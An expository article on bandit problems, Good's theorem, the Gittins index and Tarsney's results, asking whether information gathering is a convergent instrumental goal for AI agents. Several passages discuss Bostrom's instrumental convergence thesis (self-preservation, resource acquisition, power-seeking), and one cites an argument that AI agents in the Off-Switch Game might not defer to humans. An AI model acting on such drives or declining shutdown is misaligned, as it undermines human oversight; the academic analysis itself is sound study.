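# Information Gathering as a Convergent Instrumental Goal in Bandit Problems

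## Bandit problems, belief states and the question of convergence

A bandit problem is a repeated choice among fixed options whose payoffs the chooser does not know at the start. The name comes from the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit". A gambler faces a row of machines with different hidden odds and has to decide which lever to pull, how often, and when to switch. Each machine is an *arm*, each choice is a *pull*, and each pull yields a *reward*. A pull changes the gambler's beliefs about the arms but not the arms themselves.

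Herbert Robbins, an American statistician, gave the problem its now standard form in 1952, with the design of experiments in mind. The arms are treatments in a clinical trial and advertisements in online advertising, where the reward is a click. In both cases, the arm with the best record is the sensible choice if only the next pull matters, but an arm with a short or unlucky record may be better, and only further pulls can show this. *Exploration* means choosing an arm partly for the information it will provide, even though the immediate reward may be lower, while *exploitation* means choosing the arm that looks best now.

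Bandit problems also bear on a claim from the philosophy of artificial intelligence that agents with very different aims would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate ends. Information is one of the ends usually proposed. Bandit problems isolate the pursuit of information because the agent has no tools to build or rivals to outmanoeuvre, and can acquire only rewards and knowledge of the arms.

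### Rewards, horizons and the greedy policy

*Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues, 2015) defines a bandit by a set of arms, a set of possible outcomes, a probability distribution over outcomes for each arm, and a function that turns outcomes into rewards. The agent knows the function but not the distributions, which stay the same throughout. Because outcomes and rewards are separate, two agents can face the same arms but have different goals. If each arm produces a red or a blue token, one agent may score a point for red and another for blue.

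A *policy* is a rule that picks the next arm based on everything the agent has observed so far. To compare policies, we need a way to add up rewards over time. The usual method, given in Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2025), multiplies the reward t steps ahead by γᵗ, where the *discount factor* γ is between 0 and 1. The stream r₀, r₁, r₂, … is then worth r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …. At γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives after fifteen steps is worth about 0.86. At γ = 0, the agent is myopic and only the next reward counts. We can also interpret 1 − γ as the chance that the interaction ends after any given step. Under that interpretation, an agent with γ = 0.9 expects about ten pulls in all. The *horizon* is the number of pulls that remain. When it is finite and known, the agent can leave rewards undiscounted by setting γ = 1.

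The *greedy policy* always pulls the arm with the highest expected payoff on present beliefs. In *Local Bandit Approximation for Optimal Learning Problems*, Duff and Barto illustrate its limits with an agent that has two biased coins, can divide twenty flips between them, and wants as many heads as possible. Finding out which coin is better matters here only as a means to more heads. Even so, the best strategy typically includes some flips of the coin that looks worse, because early flips inform all the later ones. A greedy agent also learns from every flip, but it never chooses a flip in order to learn. Duff and Barto quote a 1965 warning from Cozzolino and colleagues that, under the same heuristic in larger problems, a very good option that looks bad at first may never be tried enough to correct that impression.

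### One state, many beliefs

Most decision problems are more complex than a bandit, and the standard model for them is the *Markov decision process*. At each step, the agent takes an action in the current *state*. The state and action together determine the probabilities of the reward and the next state, regardless of what happened earlier. In a maze, the state is the agent's position, and a step to the left changes which squares it can reach next.

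Ghavamzadeh and colleagues present a Markov decision process as a bandit with a changing state added. Conversely, a bandit is a Markov decision process with a single state, which Murphy describes as constant. Every pull leaves the same machines available.

The agent's knowledge does change, though, and writers disagree about whether to call it a state. Powell, in *On State Variables, Bandit Problems and POMDPs*, reports that a 2019 tutorial by Lazaric denied that bandit problems have a state variable. Powell disagrees. He defines the state as all the information needed to model the system from now on, which in a bandit is the agent's belief about the arms. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because Lazaric's remark is true of the machines and Powell's is true of the decision-maker's problem. The distinction still matters for any argument about what an agent gains by reaching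 a "better state", because in a bandit the better state can only be a better-informed one.

The *belief state* is the agent's current probability distribution over the unknown payoffs. Take an arm that pays 1 with unknown probability p and otherwise pays 0. A convenient way to describe beliefs about p is the Beta family of distributions. Beta(α, β) has a density proportional to p^(α−1) × (1 − p)^(β−1), and its mean is α/(α + β). Beta(1,1) is flat, so that every value of p from 0 to 1 is equally likely. Bayes' rule multiplies the density by p after a success and by 1 − p after a failure, and the product, once rescaled, is again a Beta distribution. A success therefore adds 1 to α and a failure adds 1 to β. (Readers who check this against Murphy or against Ghavamzadeh and colleagues will find a misprint in both.)

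An agent that starts from Beta(1,1) expects the arm to pay 1/2. After a success it holds Beta(2,1), whose density 2p leans towards high values, and expects 2/3. After a failure it holds Beta(1,2), with density 2(1 − p), and expects 1/3. The first two levels of the tree look like this, with the probability of each result in brackets:

```
Beta(1,1), mean 1/2
├─ success (1/2) → Beta(2,1), mean 2/3
│    ├─ success (2/3) → Beta(3,1), mean 3/4
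│    └─ failure (1/3) → Beta(2,2), mean 1/2
└─ failure (1/2) → Beta(1,2), mean 1/3
     ├─ success (1/3) → Beta(2,2), mean 1/2
     └─ failure (2/3) → Beta(1,3), mean 1/4
```

The probability of a success at each branching is the mean of the belief above it. Multiplying along the branches gives each of the three final beliefs a probability of 1/3, since two routes of probability 1/6 each lead to Beta(2,2). The three final means average 1/2, the same as the agent's initial estimate, so the agent cannot expect its estimate to go up. It can still expect the estimate to spread out, to 3/4, 1/2 or 1/4, which is useful to an agent that chooses after seeing which value came up.

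The order of results also does not matter, because a success followed by a failure leads to the same belief as a failure followed by a success. Twenty flips of two coins allow 4²⁰ (about a trillion) sequences of choices and results, but only 1,771 different sets of final counts.

### Planning through beliefs

An agent can move through this tree much as it would through a maze. It occupies one node, its choice of arm and the result of the pull determine the next, and it knows the probabilities, because its present belief supplies them. One can therefore rewrite the bandit as a Markov decision process whose states are beliefs, and solve it by ordinary planning. This is the *Bayes-adaptive problem*. Let m be the expected payoff of an arm on belief b, and let V(b) be the most that an agent with belief b can expect from there on. The value of pulling the arm is then

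m + γ × [m × V(b after a success) + (1 − m) × V(b after a failure)],

and V(b) is the largest such value among the arms. The greedy policy takes account of the first m and ignores everything in the bracket.

For example, suppose an agent has two undiscounted pulls and can choose between the Beta(1,1) arm and an arm that always returns 0.52. The greedy policy chooses the certain arm twice, for a total of 1.04. If the agent tries the uncertain arm first, it expects 0.50 from that pull. After a success, it stays with that arm and expects 2/3 from the second pull. After a failure, it switches and gets 0.52. Its expected total is 0.50 + ½ × 2/3 + ½ × 0.52, or about 1.093. The agent gives up 0.02 on the first pull and expects to gain about 0.073 on the second. An agent that had to fix both pulls in advance could not get that gain, since the uncertain arm followed by the certain one has an expected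 total of only 1.02.

The tree above is essentially the one in Bellman and Kalaba's *Dynamic Programming and Adaptive Processes* (1959). They sorted control problems by how much is known about the effects of actions. In the simplest problems every effect is known, in others only the probabilities are known, and in the hardest class they treated the probabilities are fixed but unknown. For that class they defined the state as a pair, the system's physical position and an "information pattern". They also stressed how much choosing actions stage by stage differs from choosing them all at the start. In their worked example, a controller tries to hold a quantity near zero while random shocks of 1 or 0 arrive with unknown probability. The history of shocks reduces to two integers, the number of ones and the number of zeros, and they remarked that a Beta prior has analytical advantages. In their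 journal article *On adaptive control processes* (1959), they judged both the theory and the construction of adaptive controllers to be in their infancy.

Two doctoral theses at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology took up the Bayesian approach in the following years. Silver (1963), in *Markovian Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Probabilities or Rewards*, dropped the usual assumption that the decision-maker knows the probabilities and rewards exactly. Martin's 1965 thesis became the book *Bayesian Decision Problems and Markov Chains* (1967), and Kurano (1972), in *Discrete-Time Markovian Decision Processes with an Unknown Parameter*, credited the Bayesian analysis of such processes to Martin and others. Duff (2002), in *Optimal learning*, studied the general problem under the name "Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process". He also worked on the obstacle to solving it, which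 is that the number of "hyperstates", each combining a physical state with a state of information, grows exponentially with the planning horizon. Duff and Barto point out that in a bandit, the hyperstate consists only of the state of information. Bandits are also unusually tractable because an optimal agent can score each arm separately by a number called the Gittins index.

Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024), in *BAMDP Shaping*, write that an optimal agent in such a problem must "plan through its own learning". Their example is a caterpillar that hatches on a weed, with a one-in-ten chance that a nearby bush holds better food. Crawling there uses energy. A good plan takes into account both where the caterpillar is and what it has learned, so it might check the bush and, if the bush is bare, return to the weed and stay there. If the caterpillar discounts the future steeply enough, the best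 plan is to stay on the weed and eat. Lidayan and colleagues note that an optimal agent explores only when it expects a higher return from doing so, and so may never find out which option is best.

### Information as a convergent goal

A *final goal* is something an agent values for its own sake, and a utility function over outcomes can represent it. An *instrumental goal* is a means to a final goal. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) defined convergent instrumental values as those whose attainment "would increase the chances of the agent's goal being realized" for many different final goals and in many different situations. He inferred that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them, which is the *instrumental convergence* thesis. His candidates include self-preservation, better technology and the acquisition of resources. He discussed information under cognitive enhancement,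 arguing that agents will tend to value many kinds of information as a means, although an agent may prefer to know less when knowledge takes time or effort to acquire.

A bandit problem makes both parts of the definition precise. Changing the function from outcomes to rewards varies the final goal while leaving the machines as they are. Changing the prior beliefs, the horizon or the other available arms varies the situation. An agent that wants red tokens and one that wants blue tokens face mirror-image trees, and from a flat prior they have the same reason to test an untried machine, while an agent that values both colours equally has no reason to test any machine.

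Bostrom also objected to the term "basic drives", which Stephen Omohundro had used for tendencies that will be present in advanced AI systems unless something explicitly counteracts them. Bostrom thought the term suggested a felt urge that people sometimes resist by willpower. He observed that most people have good instrumental reasons to file a tax return, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it. Similarly, the planner in the two-pull example tries the uncertain arm because 1.093 is more than 1.04, and nothing in its design corresponds to curiosity.

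Whether information gathering in bandits is a convergent goal, and whether it is an ominous one, comes down to three questions:

- Is information useful for most goals? This concerns only whether an agent could do better with it than without it.
- Is it worth its price? In the two-pull example the price was 0.02 and the agent should pay. Had the sure arm paid 0.60, trying the uncertain one would have brought the expected total down from 1.20 to about 1.13.
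- Does gathering it count as seeking power? If power is the range of results an agent can bring about, the answer depends on how one measures that range, since an agent that has tested an arm can choose better while the machines, their odds and the available pulls stay as they were.

One long-standing view in decision theory is that free information serves almost any goal. The theory of optimal bandit play accounts for the value of information through the Gittins index, the sure payoff per pull that would leave an optimal agent indifferent between taking it and playing an uncertain arm. Some results instead support the view that exploration depends on the agent's patience, its priors and the structure of the arms. An agent in a bandit arguably gains no power by learning, because no pull enlarges the set of things it can do. Another approach is to work out what share of possible reward functions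 favours exploring when exploring means giving up some reward. Experimenters record how reward-trained agents and language models divide their pulls among the arms.

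## The view that information serves almost any goal

The case for information as a convergent instrumental goal is strongest when the agent gives up nothing to get it. The agent can look before choosing and still make the choice it would have made without looking, so looking seems to risk nothing, whatever the agent wants. The statistician I. J. Good published a short proof of this in 1967, now known as Good's theorem. Skyrms reports in *The Value of Knowledge* that Leonard Savage had already proved a form of it in 1954, and that Frank Ramsey had sketched a version in two manuscript pages in the 1920s.

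### A free look at an unknown arm

Suppose an agent will make a single pull, so that nothing the pull reveals can be of use later. A sure arm pays 0.6. An unknown arm pays either 1 every time or 0 every time, and the agent considers these equally likely. If it has to choose now, it takes the sure arm, because the unknown one has an expected payoff of only 0.5. But suppose it can first watch somebody else pull the unknown arm, at no cost to itself. With two possible results and two arms, it has four plans:

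| Choice if the look shows 1 | Choice if the look shows 0 | Expected payoff |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sure arm | Sure arm | 0.6 |
| Unknown arm | Unknown arm | 0.5 |
| Unknown arm | Sure arm | ½ × 1 + ½ × 0.6 = 0.8 |
| Sure arm | Unknown arm | ½ × 0.6 + ½ × 0 = 0.3 |

The first two plans ignore the look, so they are the only ones an agent can follow without looking. The third is the best of the four. The value of information is the best expected payoff with the look minus the best without it, here 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2.

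Information is worth less when it is less reliable. Suppose the agent instead hears a tip about the unknown arm that is right with probability q. After a favourable tip, it believes with probability q that the arm pays 1, so it follows the tip only if q is above 0.6. At q = 0.8, its expected payoff is ½ × 0.8 + ½ × 0.6 = 0.7. At q = 0.55, it takes the sure arm whatever it hears, so the tip is worth nothing. Even at q = 0.8, the agent will follow the tip to a worthless arm one time in ten, and it would then have done better without the tip. Good's theorem allows for such losses because it concerns only the payoff an agent can expect before it receives the information.

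### Why looking cannot lower expected utility

Let h stand for a possible state of the arms, a for an act, and u(a, h) for the utility of that act in that state. An agent that chooses now can expect

V(now) = maxₐ Σₕ P(h) u(a, h).

If it looks first and sees result e, its probabilities become P(h | e), and it picks the act that is best on those. Before looking, it does not know which result it will see, so it weights each by its probability:

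V(look) = Σₑ P(e) maxₐ Σₕ P(h | e) u(a, h).

The proof that V(look) is at least as large as V(now) takes three steps.

1. Let a* be the act that is best now. Since P(h) = Σₑ P(e) P(h | e), the present expected utility of a* is the average of its expected utilities after each possible result. So V(now) = Σₑ P(e) Σₕ P(h | e) u(a*, h).
2. After any result, a* is still available. The best act after that result is therefore at least as good as a* is after that result.
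3. Multiplying both sides by P(e) and adding over all results gives V(look) ≥ V(now).

The gain is strictly positive if at least one possible result would make some other act better than a*. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, compare the argument to the case of a government choosing among several tax regimes to maximise total net income. If it picks the best regime for each state separately, the total is at least as high as under any single national regime.

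Skyrms presents the same result as a graph. In the example above, let p be the agent's probability that the unknown arm pays 1. If the agent chooses without looking, its expected payoff is the larger of 0.6 and p, so the line is flat up to p = 0.6 and then rises. If it looks first, its expected payoff is 0.6 + 0.4p, a straight line joining the two ends of the first. The gap between the lines is the value of looking. It is 0.2 at p = 0.5 and peaks at 0.24 at p = 0.6, where the two arms seem equally good. It is zero at p = 0 and p = 1, where the agent has nothing to learn.

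The theorem supports a claim about convergence because its proof works for any utility function u, whatever the agent wants. The same idea appears elsewhere in philosophy. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin describes epistemic instrumentalism, the view that people have reason to believe what the evidence supports because doing so helps with almost any goal. He notes that this view is controversial.

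The proof also covers a long series of pulls if each "act" is a complete policy for all of them. An agent that gets a free look at one arm before a thousand pulls can still follow the policy it would have followed anyway, so the look cannot lower its expected total reward, whatever the discount factor.

### Bostrom's qualifications

Bostrom based his claim about information on this model. In a footnote, he pointed out that the value of information is never negative and that it is zero for anything the agent knows will never affect its decisions. He added that the model's idealisations often fail in practice. It leaves out agents that care about knowledge (or ignorance) for its own sake and agents whose minds are transparent to others.

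He also gave reasons why an agent might not want to know more. Reliable expert advice can make the agent's own knowledge unnecessary. An agent with incoherent beliefs is open to a set of bets that guarantees it a loss, but it has little reason to fix those beliefs if it never expects to meet a bookmaker clever enough to offer the bets. He also cited the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its own brain, which it now needs less. Similarly, in a bandit problem with a fixed number of pulls, the information from the last pull is useless because no later choice can depend on it.

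In another of Bostrom's examples, by contrast, even a very limited final goal can give an agent a reason to gather information indefinitely. An agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips cannot be completely certain, after making them, that it counted correctly or that every clip meets the specification. It could therefore run a test, correct any mistake, and test again. Each test is worth less than the one before, but Bostrom argued that the agent would keep testing as long as no other action had a higher expected utility.

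This conclusion depends on the agent having no better use for its time. The paperclip agent can keep running tests forever only because it has already made its paperclips. Skyrms considers an agent that can always get more free information and postpone its decision. If it always does so, it never acts. Good's theorem does not justify this, because the theorem compares choosing now with choosing after looking.

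### Free information and randomly chosen goals

Bostrom wrote of a "wide range" of final goals without saying how wide. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) makes the claim precise by imagining an agent with a random utility function. The agent moves through a finite tree of choices and chance events that ends in one of at least three possible outcomes. A strategy specifies what the agent will do at each choice, which may include choosing at random. Each strategy produces a *lottery*, a probability distribution over the final outcomes, so each tree offers the agent a set of lotteries.

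A utility function gives every outcome a number from 0 to 1. Tarsney calls it randomly generated if it comes from a probability distribution that meets three conditions:

- *Symmetry*: exchanging the utilities of any outcomes leaves the probability unchanged, so no outcome is a favourite in advance.
- *Regularity*: every region of possible utility functions with non-zero volume has a non-zero probability.
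- *Non-uniformity*: the probability that the agent values all outcomes equally is zero.

A *random agent* maximises the expectation of such a function and breaks ties at random. Suppose a ranking places one tree above another, and a random agent must choose between them. The ranking is *weakly* convergent if the agent is always at least as likely to choose the higher tree as the lower one, *strictly* convergent if it is always more likely to choose the higher tree, and *absolutely* convergent if it always chooses the higher tree with probability 1. Each must hold for every distribution that meets the three conditions.

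Tarsney then defines power as the range of lotteries an agent can bring about. His Proposition 1 compares trees where one tree's set of lotteries includes the other's. Ranking trees by inclusion is weakly convergent, because an agent with the larger set can bring about anything in the smaller one. If the larger set contains something extra, the ranking is strictly convergent. For any extra lottery, some utility function rates it above everything in the smaller set, and so do all sufficiently similar functions. By regularity, there is some chance that the agent has one of these functions. Absolute convergence does not follow, since other agents may have no use for the extra lotteries.

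Proposition 2 gives a condition under which nearly every agent prefers the larger of two sets of lotteries. The condition is that the smaller set lies entirely in the *interior* of the larger one, so the larger set extends beyond it in every direction. An agent can then start from its favorite lottery in the smaller set and move a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one. The agent prefers the resulting lottery, which is still in the larger set. This works for any agent that does not value all outcomes equally, so the ranking is absolutely convergent.

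Tarsney applies both propositions to information. An agent that gathers free information goes through a chance event and then faces its original choice with new beliefs. It can take the same act whatever it learns, and the resulting lotteries average out to the one it would have had without the information. The set of lotteries therefore never shrinks. In general, this establishes only the weak grade of convergence. Free information reaches the higher grades in only some situations, as three bandits with a single pull illustrate.

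With only one arm, a free look tells the agent what it will get but gives it no way to change the outcome. The set of lotteries stays the same, and a random agent is exactly as likely to look as not to look, so the convergence is only weak.

Now add a sure arm that gives outcome S, and let the unknown arm give either outcome A every time or outcome B every time, with equal probability. An agent that doesn't look can get S for certain, an even chance of A or B, or a mixture of these. An agent that looks can also get an even chance of A or S, by taking A if the look reveals it and S otherwise, and can get an even chance of B or S in the same way. Looking therefore enlarges the set of options, so the convergence is strict. But it helps only agents that rank S between A and B. An agent that likes S best will take the sure arm regardless of what it sees, and one that likes S least will take the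 unknown arm. If ties between outcomes have probability zero, symmetry makes each outcome equally likely to be the middle one, so a third of random agents gain from looking. The rest are indifferent, and half of them look by chance, so a random agent looks with probability 2/3.

The absolute grade is also possible. Suppose three unlabelled machines dispense red, blue and green tokens, one colour each, with every arrangement equally likely. Before looking, the agent has a one-third chance of each colour whichever machine it chooses. After looking at all three, it can get any colour it likes, or any lottery over the colours. The original lottery lies in the interior of this set of options, so every agent that prefers some colours to others gains from looking.

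### Is the result trivial?

Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, argues that power can be made useful by definition. If "power" means the ability to pursue one's ends effectively and without cost, then more of it is useful. Free birthday candles and a free ability to dance the Macarena are useful in the same sense, yet nobody expects superintelligent machines to pursue either. Gallow also distinguishes between what would be useful to *have* and what it is rational to *pursue*. Being a billionaire might help him achieve his ends, but he is unlikely to try to become one because it would take time and he might fail.

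Tarsney quotes the objection about triviality and grants that his first two propositions are elementary, but he denies that they are tautologies. He points out that Gallow's definition refers to the agent's own ends, whereas his does not. He also gives two reasons for thinking that the propositions matter. First, they have consequences for what agents will give up. If one set of lotteries lies in the interior of another, any agent that does not value all outcomes equally will accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to get the larger set. If the larger set merely includes the smaller, some agents will do so. Second, the propositions unify separate claims about survival, information and resources. Tarsney concedes that real options are seldom related so neatly and that information is almost never completely free, but he considers the idealisation useful.

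This answers the charge of tautology better than it answers the comparison with candles. A free candle that makes even one new lottery possible also satisfies the conditions for strict convergence, so strict convergence alone does not set information apart. Absolute convergence is more demanding, and the look at the three token machines meets its conditions. But Proposition 2 guarantees only that each agent would give up *something* for the look. With the sure arm and the unknown arm, an agent that ranks S in the middle should give up at most half the difference in utility between S and whichever of A and B is closer to it. If A is worth 1 and B is worth 0, that comes to 0.2 when S is worth 0.6, but only 0.025 when S is worth 0.95. Gallow's distinction between having and pursuing therefore matters whenever an agent must give something up to get information. This is usually the case in a bandit,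 because the player learns about an arm by using a pull on it.

### When free information does harm

*Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) lists the main conditions of Good's theorem. The agent's acts must not affect the probabilities of the states they depend on. Its later choices must be consistent with its present plans. It must have a single, well-behaved prior probability distribution. Whether a failure can occur in a single-player bandit problem depends on which condition is violated.

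One way information can leave an agent worse off is through other agents. London and Mohseni credit Hirshleifer (1971) with showing that people can end up worse off because of how others respond when someone acquires information. Gallow describes an agent that wants only paperclips and faces a perfect predictor. The predictor has already given it 100 paperclips if it predicted that the agent would later hand one back. The agent judges acts by how good the news of choosing them would be, so it will hand one back if it does not know the prediction. If it does know, it will keep the paperclip, because it already knows whether it received the 100. Foreseeing this, it gives up 90 paperclips to remain ignorant, expecting to finish with 9 instead of none. Neither problem can arise in a bandit played alone, because nobody predicts the player's choices or reacts to them.

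The fixed machines rule out another kind of failure, where a test destroys the thing being tested. Skyrms illustrates it with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry. When the time comes to use it, he says he is sure it is dry because he lit it a little while ago.

Ahmed and Salow add a case in which the observation is inexact. A clock hand can point to any of 60 positions, and a glance narrows these to the true one and its two neighbours, but the viewer can't tell exactly which three remain. Before or after glancing, the viewer can pay 60 cents for a bet on "odd" or "even" that returns a dollar if correct. The two neighbours always have the opposite parity to the true position, so the glance always leads to a losing bet. The problem does not arise in a standard bandit, where the player sees each payoff exactly.

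Other failures originate in the agent and can also occur in bandit problems. One occurs when the agent does not maximise expected utility. Suppose one arm pays $1 million for certain, and another pays $5 million with probability 0.10, $1 million with probability 0.89, and nothing with probability 0.01. Many people choose the certain million. But if the 0.89 chance of $1 million is replaced with nothing in both arms, most of them switch to the chance of $5 million. This is the Allais paradox. No expected-utility maximiser with fixed goals can have both preferences, because the change affects both arms equally.

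Ahmed and Salow show that such a person has reason to avoid a free look. Suppose the look would reveal whether the 0.89 event has occurred. If it has not, both problems reduce to the same choice between a certain $1 million and a 10/11 chance of $5 million. Whichever option the person would then take, it conflicts with their current preference in one of the two problems, and in that problem they would rather not look.

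Philosophers disagree about whether such preferences are irrational or expected utility theory is too strict, and Ahmed and Salow take no side. Buchak (2010), in *Instrumental rationality, epistemic rationality, and evidence-gathering*, argues that it is sometimes instrumentally rational to decide without looking for more evidence, because the risk of misleading evidence can outweigh the possible gains. Campbell-Moore and Salow (2019) argue that if this kind of risk avoidance is rational, then avoiding evidence can even be epistemically commendable.

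An agent that does maximise expected utility may still distrust itself. In *Rational Aversion to Information*, Neth imagines Ann, who can watch one flip of a coin of unknown bias before betting on the next. If the first flip lands heads, she should assign heads a probability of 2/3 on the second. A modest bet on heads that wins or loses $1 is then worth $1/3 on average, while a reckless one that wins $2 or loses $10 is worth −$2. But Ann suspects that she might overreact, become more than 90 per cent confident, and take the reckless bet. (Neth sets her mistaken confidence at exactly 90 per cent, where the two bets would tie.) If ε is her probability of overreacting, watching the flip is worth ⅓(1 − ε) − 2ε. This is negative when ε is greater than 1/7, in which case she does better to bet without watching or not to bet at all.

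Ann is alone with a coin, so an agent alone with a row of slot machines could be in the same position. The ideal planner of the Bayes-adaptive problem could not, because the calculation of V(b) assumes that the agent will update by Bayes' rule and choose the best arm at every later step. Neth argues that no physical agent, human or artificial, should be certain that it will do this, since any of them can malfunction. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, discusses the Off-Switch Game, a model in which AI agents defer to humans because they are uncertain what humans want. He gives two reasons to doubt that they would always defer, one of which is that they might not value learning.

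## How the optimal bandit policy puts a price on information

Good's theorem applies when an agent can gather information without giving anything up, but in a bandit, each pull spent learning about one arm could have gone to another. The theory of optimal play lets one calculate when exploring is worthwhile and how much immediate reward the agent should give up for it. It supports the view that an agent can explore without curiosity or a separate reward for learning. The agent only has to maximise its total reward while treating its own beliefs as part of its situation, and it will then explore whenever doing so increases the total reward it expects.

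### Maximising reward over beliefs

Suppose there are k arms, each paying 1 or 0, and the result of one arm carries no news about the others. Let bᵢ be the agent's belief about arm i and mᵢ the expected payoff on that belief. Let bᵢ⁺ and bᵢ⁻ be the beliefs after a success and after a failure. The value formula of the Bayes-adaptive problem, known as the *Bellman equation*, then reads:

V(b₁, …, bₖ) = maxᵢ { mᵢ + γ [mᵢ V(…, bᵢ⁺, …) + (1 − mᵢ) V(…, bᵢ⁻, …)] }.

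Every quantity in the equation is an expected payoff, and no term rewards the agent for becoming less uncertain. Information matters only through the term in square brackets. By Good's theorem, information can raise the value of that term but, on average, never lowers it.

In the earlier two-pull example, raising the sure payoff from 0.52 to 0.54 doubles the expected payoff given up on the first pull by trying the Beta(1,1) arm, from 0.02 to 0.04. It also cuts the expected gain on the second pull from about 0.073 to 0.063. Trying the arm first is still better, with an expected total of about 1.103, compared with 1.08 for taking the sure payoff twice.

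The equation is hard to solve when there are many arms because, as Chakravorty and Mahajan (2014) point out in *Multi-Armed Bandits, Gittins Index, and Its Calculation*, the number of combined states grows exponentially with the number of arms. Ten arms with 100 possible belief states each have 100¹⁰ combined states. For a long time, many people thought the problem was hopeless. In *The Gittins Index*, Scully and Terenin (2025) retell a story in which a well-known researcher was asked what he would say if someone had solved it. He replied that it was not the sort of problem that can be solved.

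### Retiring on a sure payoff

The solution starts from a smaller problem, with one uncertain arm and one arm that always gives a reward of λ. Pulling the fixed arm doesn't change the agent's beliefs, so if that arm is the best choice now, it will still be the best choice at every later pull. The agent may as well never return to the uncertain arm, even though that arm might in fact be better.

Edwards (2019), in *Practical Calculation of Gittins Indices for Multi-armed Bandits*, writes the value of this problem as the larger of two amounts:

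V(b) = max { m + γ [m V(b⁺) + (1 − m) V(b⁻)], λ/(1 − γ) }.

The first is the value of pulling the uncertain arm at least once more. The second is the value of receiving λ forever, since 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ). The agent should pull if λ is low and retire if it is high. The arm's *Gittins index* is the λ at which the two amounts are equal. The index is named after John Gittins, a British statistician, but *Regret Analysis of the Finite-Horizon Gittins Index Strategy for Multi-Armed Bandits* (Lattimore, 2015) credits Bradt and colleagues with an earlier version, from 1956, for a fixed number of pulls and a single uncertain arm.

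With a fixed number of undiscounted pulls, one can find the break-even payoff of the Beta(1,1) arm by hand. If one pull remains, the agent compares the arm's expected payoff of 1/2 with λ, so the break-even payoff is 1/2.

If two pulls remain and λ lies between 1/3 and 2/3, the agent that tries the arm will stay after a success and retire after a failure. It expects

1/2 + ½ × 2/3 + ½ × λ = 5/6 + λ/2.

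Retiring at once brings 2λ. The two are equal at λ = 5/9, or about 0.556.

With three pulls, the agent has to plan one result further ahead. Suppose λ is a little below 0.6.

- After a success, the arm's expected payoff is 2/3 and two pulls remain. The agent pulls again. A second success raises the expected payoff to 3/4 and the agent stays, while a failure lowers it to 1/2 and the agent retires. These two pulls are worth 2/3 + 2/3 × 3/4 + 1/3 × λ, or 7/6 + λ/3, which is more than 2λ.
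- After a failure, the expected payoff is 1/3. Even a success on the next pull would only bring it back to 1/2, which is less than λ, so the agent retires at once and collects 2λ.

Trying the arm is therefore worth 1/2 + 1/2 × (7/6 + λ/3) + 1/2 × 2λ, which simplifies to 13/12 + 7λ/6. Retiring is worth 3λ, so the break-even payoff is 13/22, or about 0.591. The agent expects 1/2 from the next pull in all three cases, and only the number of later pulls that could benefit from the result changes.

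### The index as a rate of return

The same number has a second definition that does not mention a sure payoff. A *stopping rule* tells the agent when to abandon the arm on the basis of the results so far. Let τ be the number of pulls it makes before stopping. Yao (2006), in *Some results on the Gittins index for a normal reward process*, gives the index as

index = max over stopping rules with τ ≥ 1 of E[r₀ + γr₁ + … + γ^(τ−1) r_(τ−1)] / E[1 + γ + … + γ^(τ−1)].

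The numerator is the expected discounted reward up to the stop, and the denominator is the expected discounted number of pulls. The index is the highest average payoff per pull that an agent can get from the arm by choosing when to stop. The two definitions agree because an agent at the break-even point gives up λ for the arm's rewards on each pull until it stops, then collects λ on every pull afterwards.

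For the Beta(1,1) arm, a simple rule is to stop at the first failure. The probability that the first n pulls all succeed is 1/(n + 1). With at most three pulls, the expected number of successes under this rule is 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 = 13/12, and the expected number of pulls is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 = 11/6. The ratio of expected successes to expected pulls is again 13/22. With at most four pulls, it is 77/125, or 0.616.

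When the horizon is infinite, a better rule forgives a failure that follows enough successes, so stopping at the first one gives only a lower bound on the index. Russo (2019), in *A Note on the Equivalence of Upper Confidence Bounds and Gittins Indices*, obtains an upper bound by imagining that the first pull reveals the arm's true quality. An agent with such a generous arm would stay forever if the quality exceeded λ and retire otherwise. For the Beta(1,1) arm, its break-even point solves

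1/2 − λ + [γ/(1 − γ)] × (1 − λ)²/2 = 0.

*Gittens Index*, an online glossary entry from 2019 whose title misspells the name, reproduces some values for γ = 0.75 from Gittins's 1979 paper. *Gittens Index* (2019) labels the two Beta parameters as wins and losses and gives 0.6211 for one of each. Solving the retirement equation numerically gives the values for more patient agents:

| Discount factor | Expected number of pulls, 1/(1 − γ) | Lower bound | Index of Beta(1,1) | Upper bound |
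| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.75 | 4 | 0.612 | 0.621 | 0.667 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.677 | 0.703 | 0.760 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.793 | 0.870 | 0.909 |

At γ = 0.99, an agent should thus prefer an untried arm with an expected payoff of 0.50 to a sure 0.85 on every pull. The agent will probably abandon the arm soon, but if the arm turns out to pay 0.95, the agent can collect the extra 0.10 per pull for a long time.

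The index can never be lower than the arm's expected payoff, m. Pulling once and then leaving is a permitted stopping rule with an average payoff of m, and the best rule must do at least as well. Likewise, an agent offered λ = m loses nothing on average by pulling once first, since it can still retire afterwards. If a success would raise the arm's expected payoff above m, the agent can keep pulling after one and do better than m on average, so the index is strictly higher than m. The *exploration bonus* is the index minus m, which is how much more than the arm's expected payoff a sure alternative must offer for the agent to be willing to give up the arm. For the untried arm, the bonus is about 0.12 at γ = 0.75 and about 0.37 at γ = 0.99.

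Edwards computes each index by repeatedly halving an interval that must contain it. At each step, the program sets λ to the midpoint and works backwards from a distant pull to determine whether the arm is still worth trying. It then keeps the half that contains the index. Computing the indices for 5,151 belief states to an accuracy of 0.0001 took just over four minutes.

### The index theorem and Weber's argument

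Gittins and Jones showed in 1974 that solving these small problems also solves the large one. An agent that faces many independent arms and discounts rewards geometrically (by the same factor γ at each step) maximises its expected reward by always pulling the arm with the highest current index. It doesn't need to consider combinations of beliefs. For the ten arms with 100 states each, it needs 1,000 index values, and after each pull it looks up only one new value.

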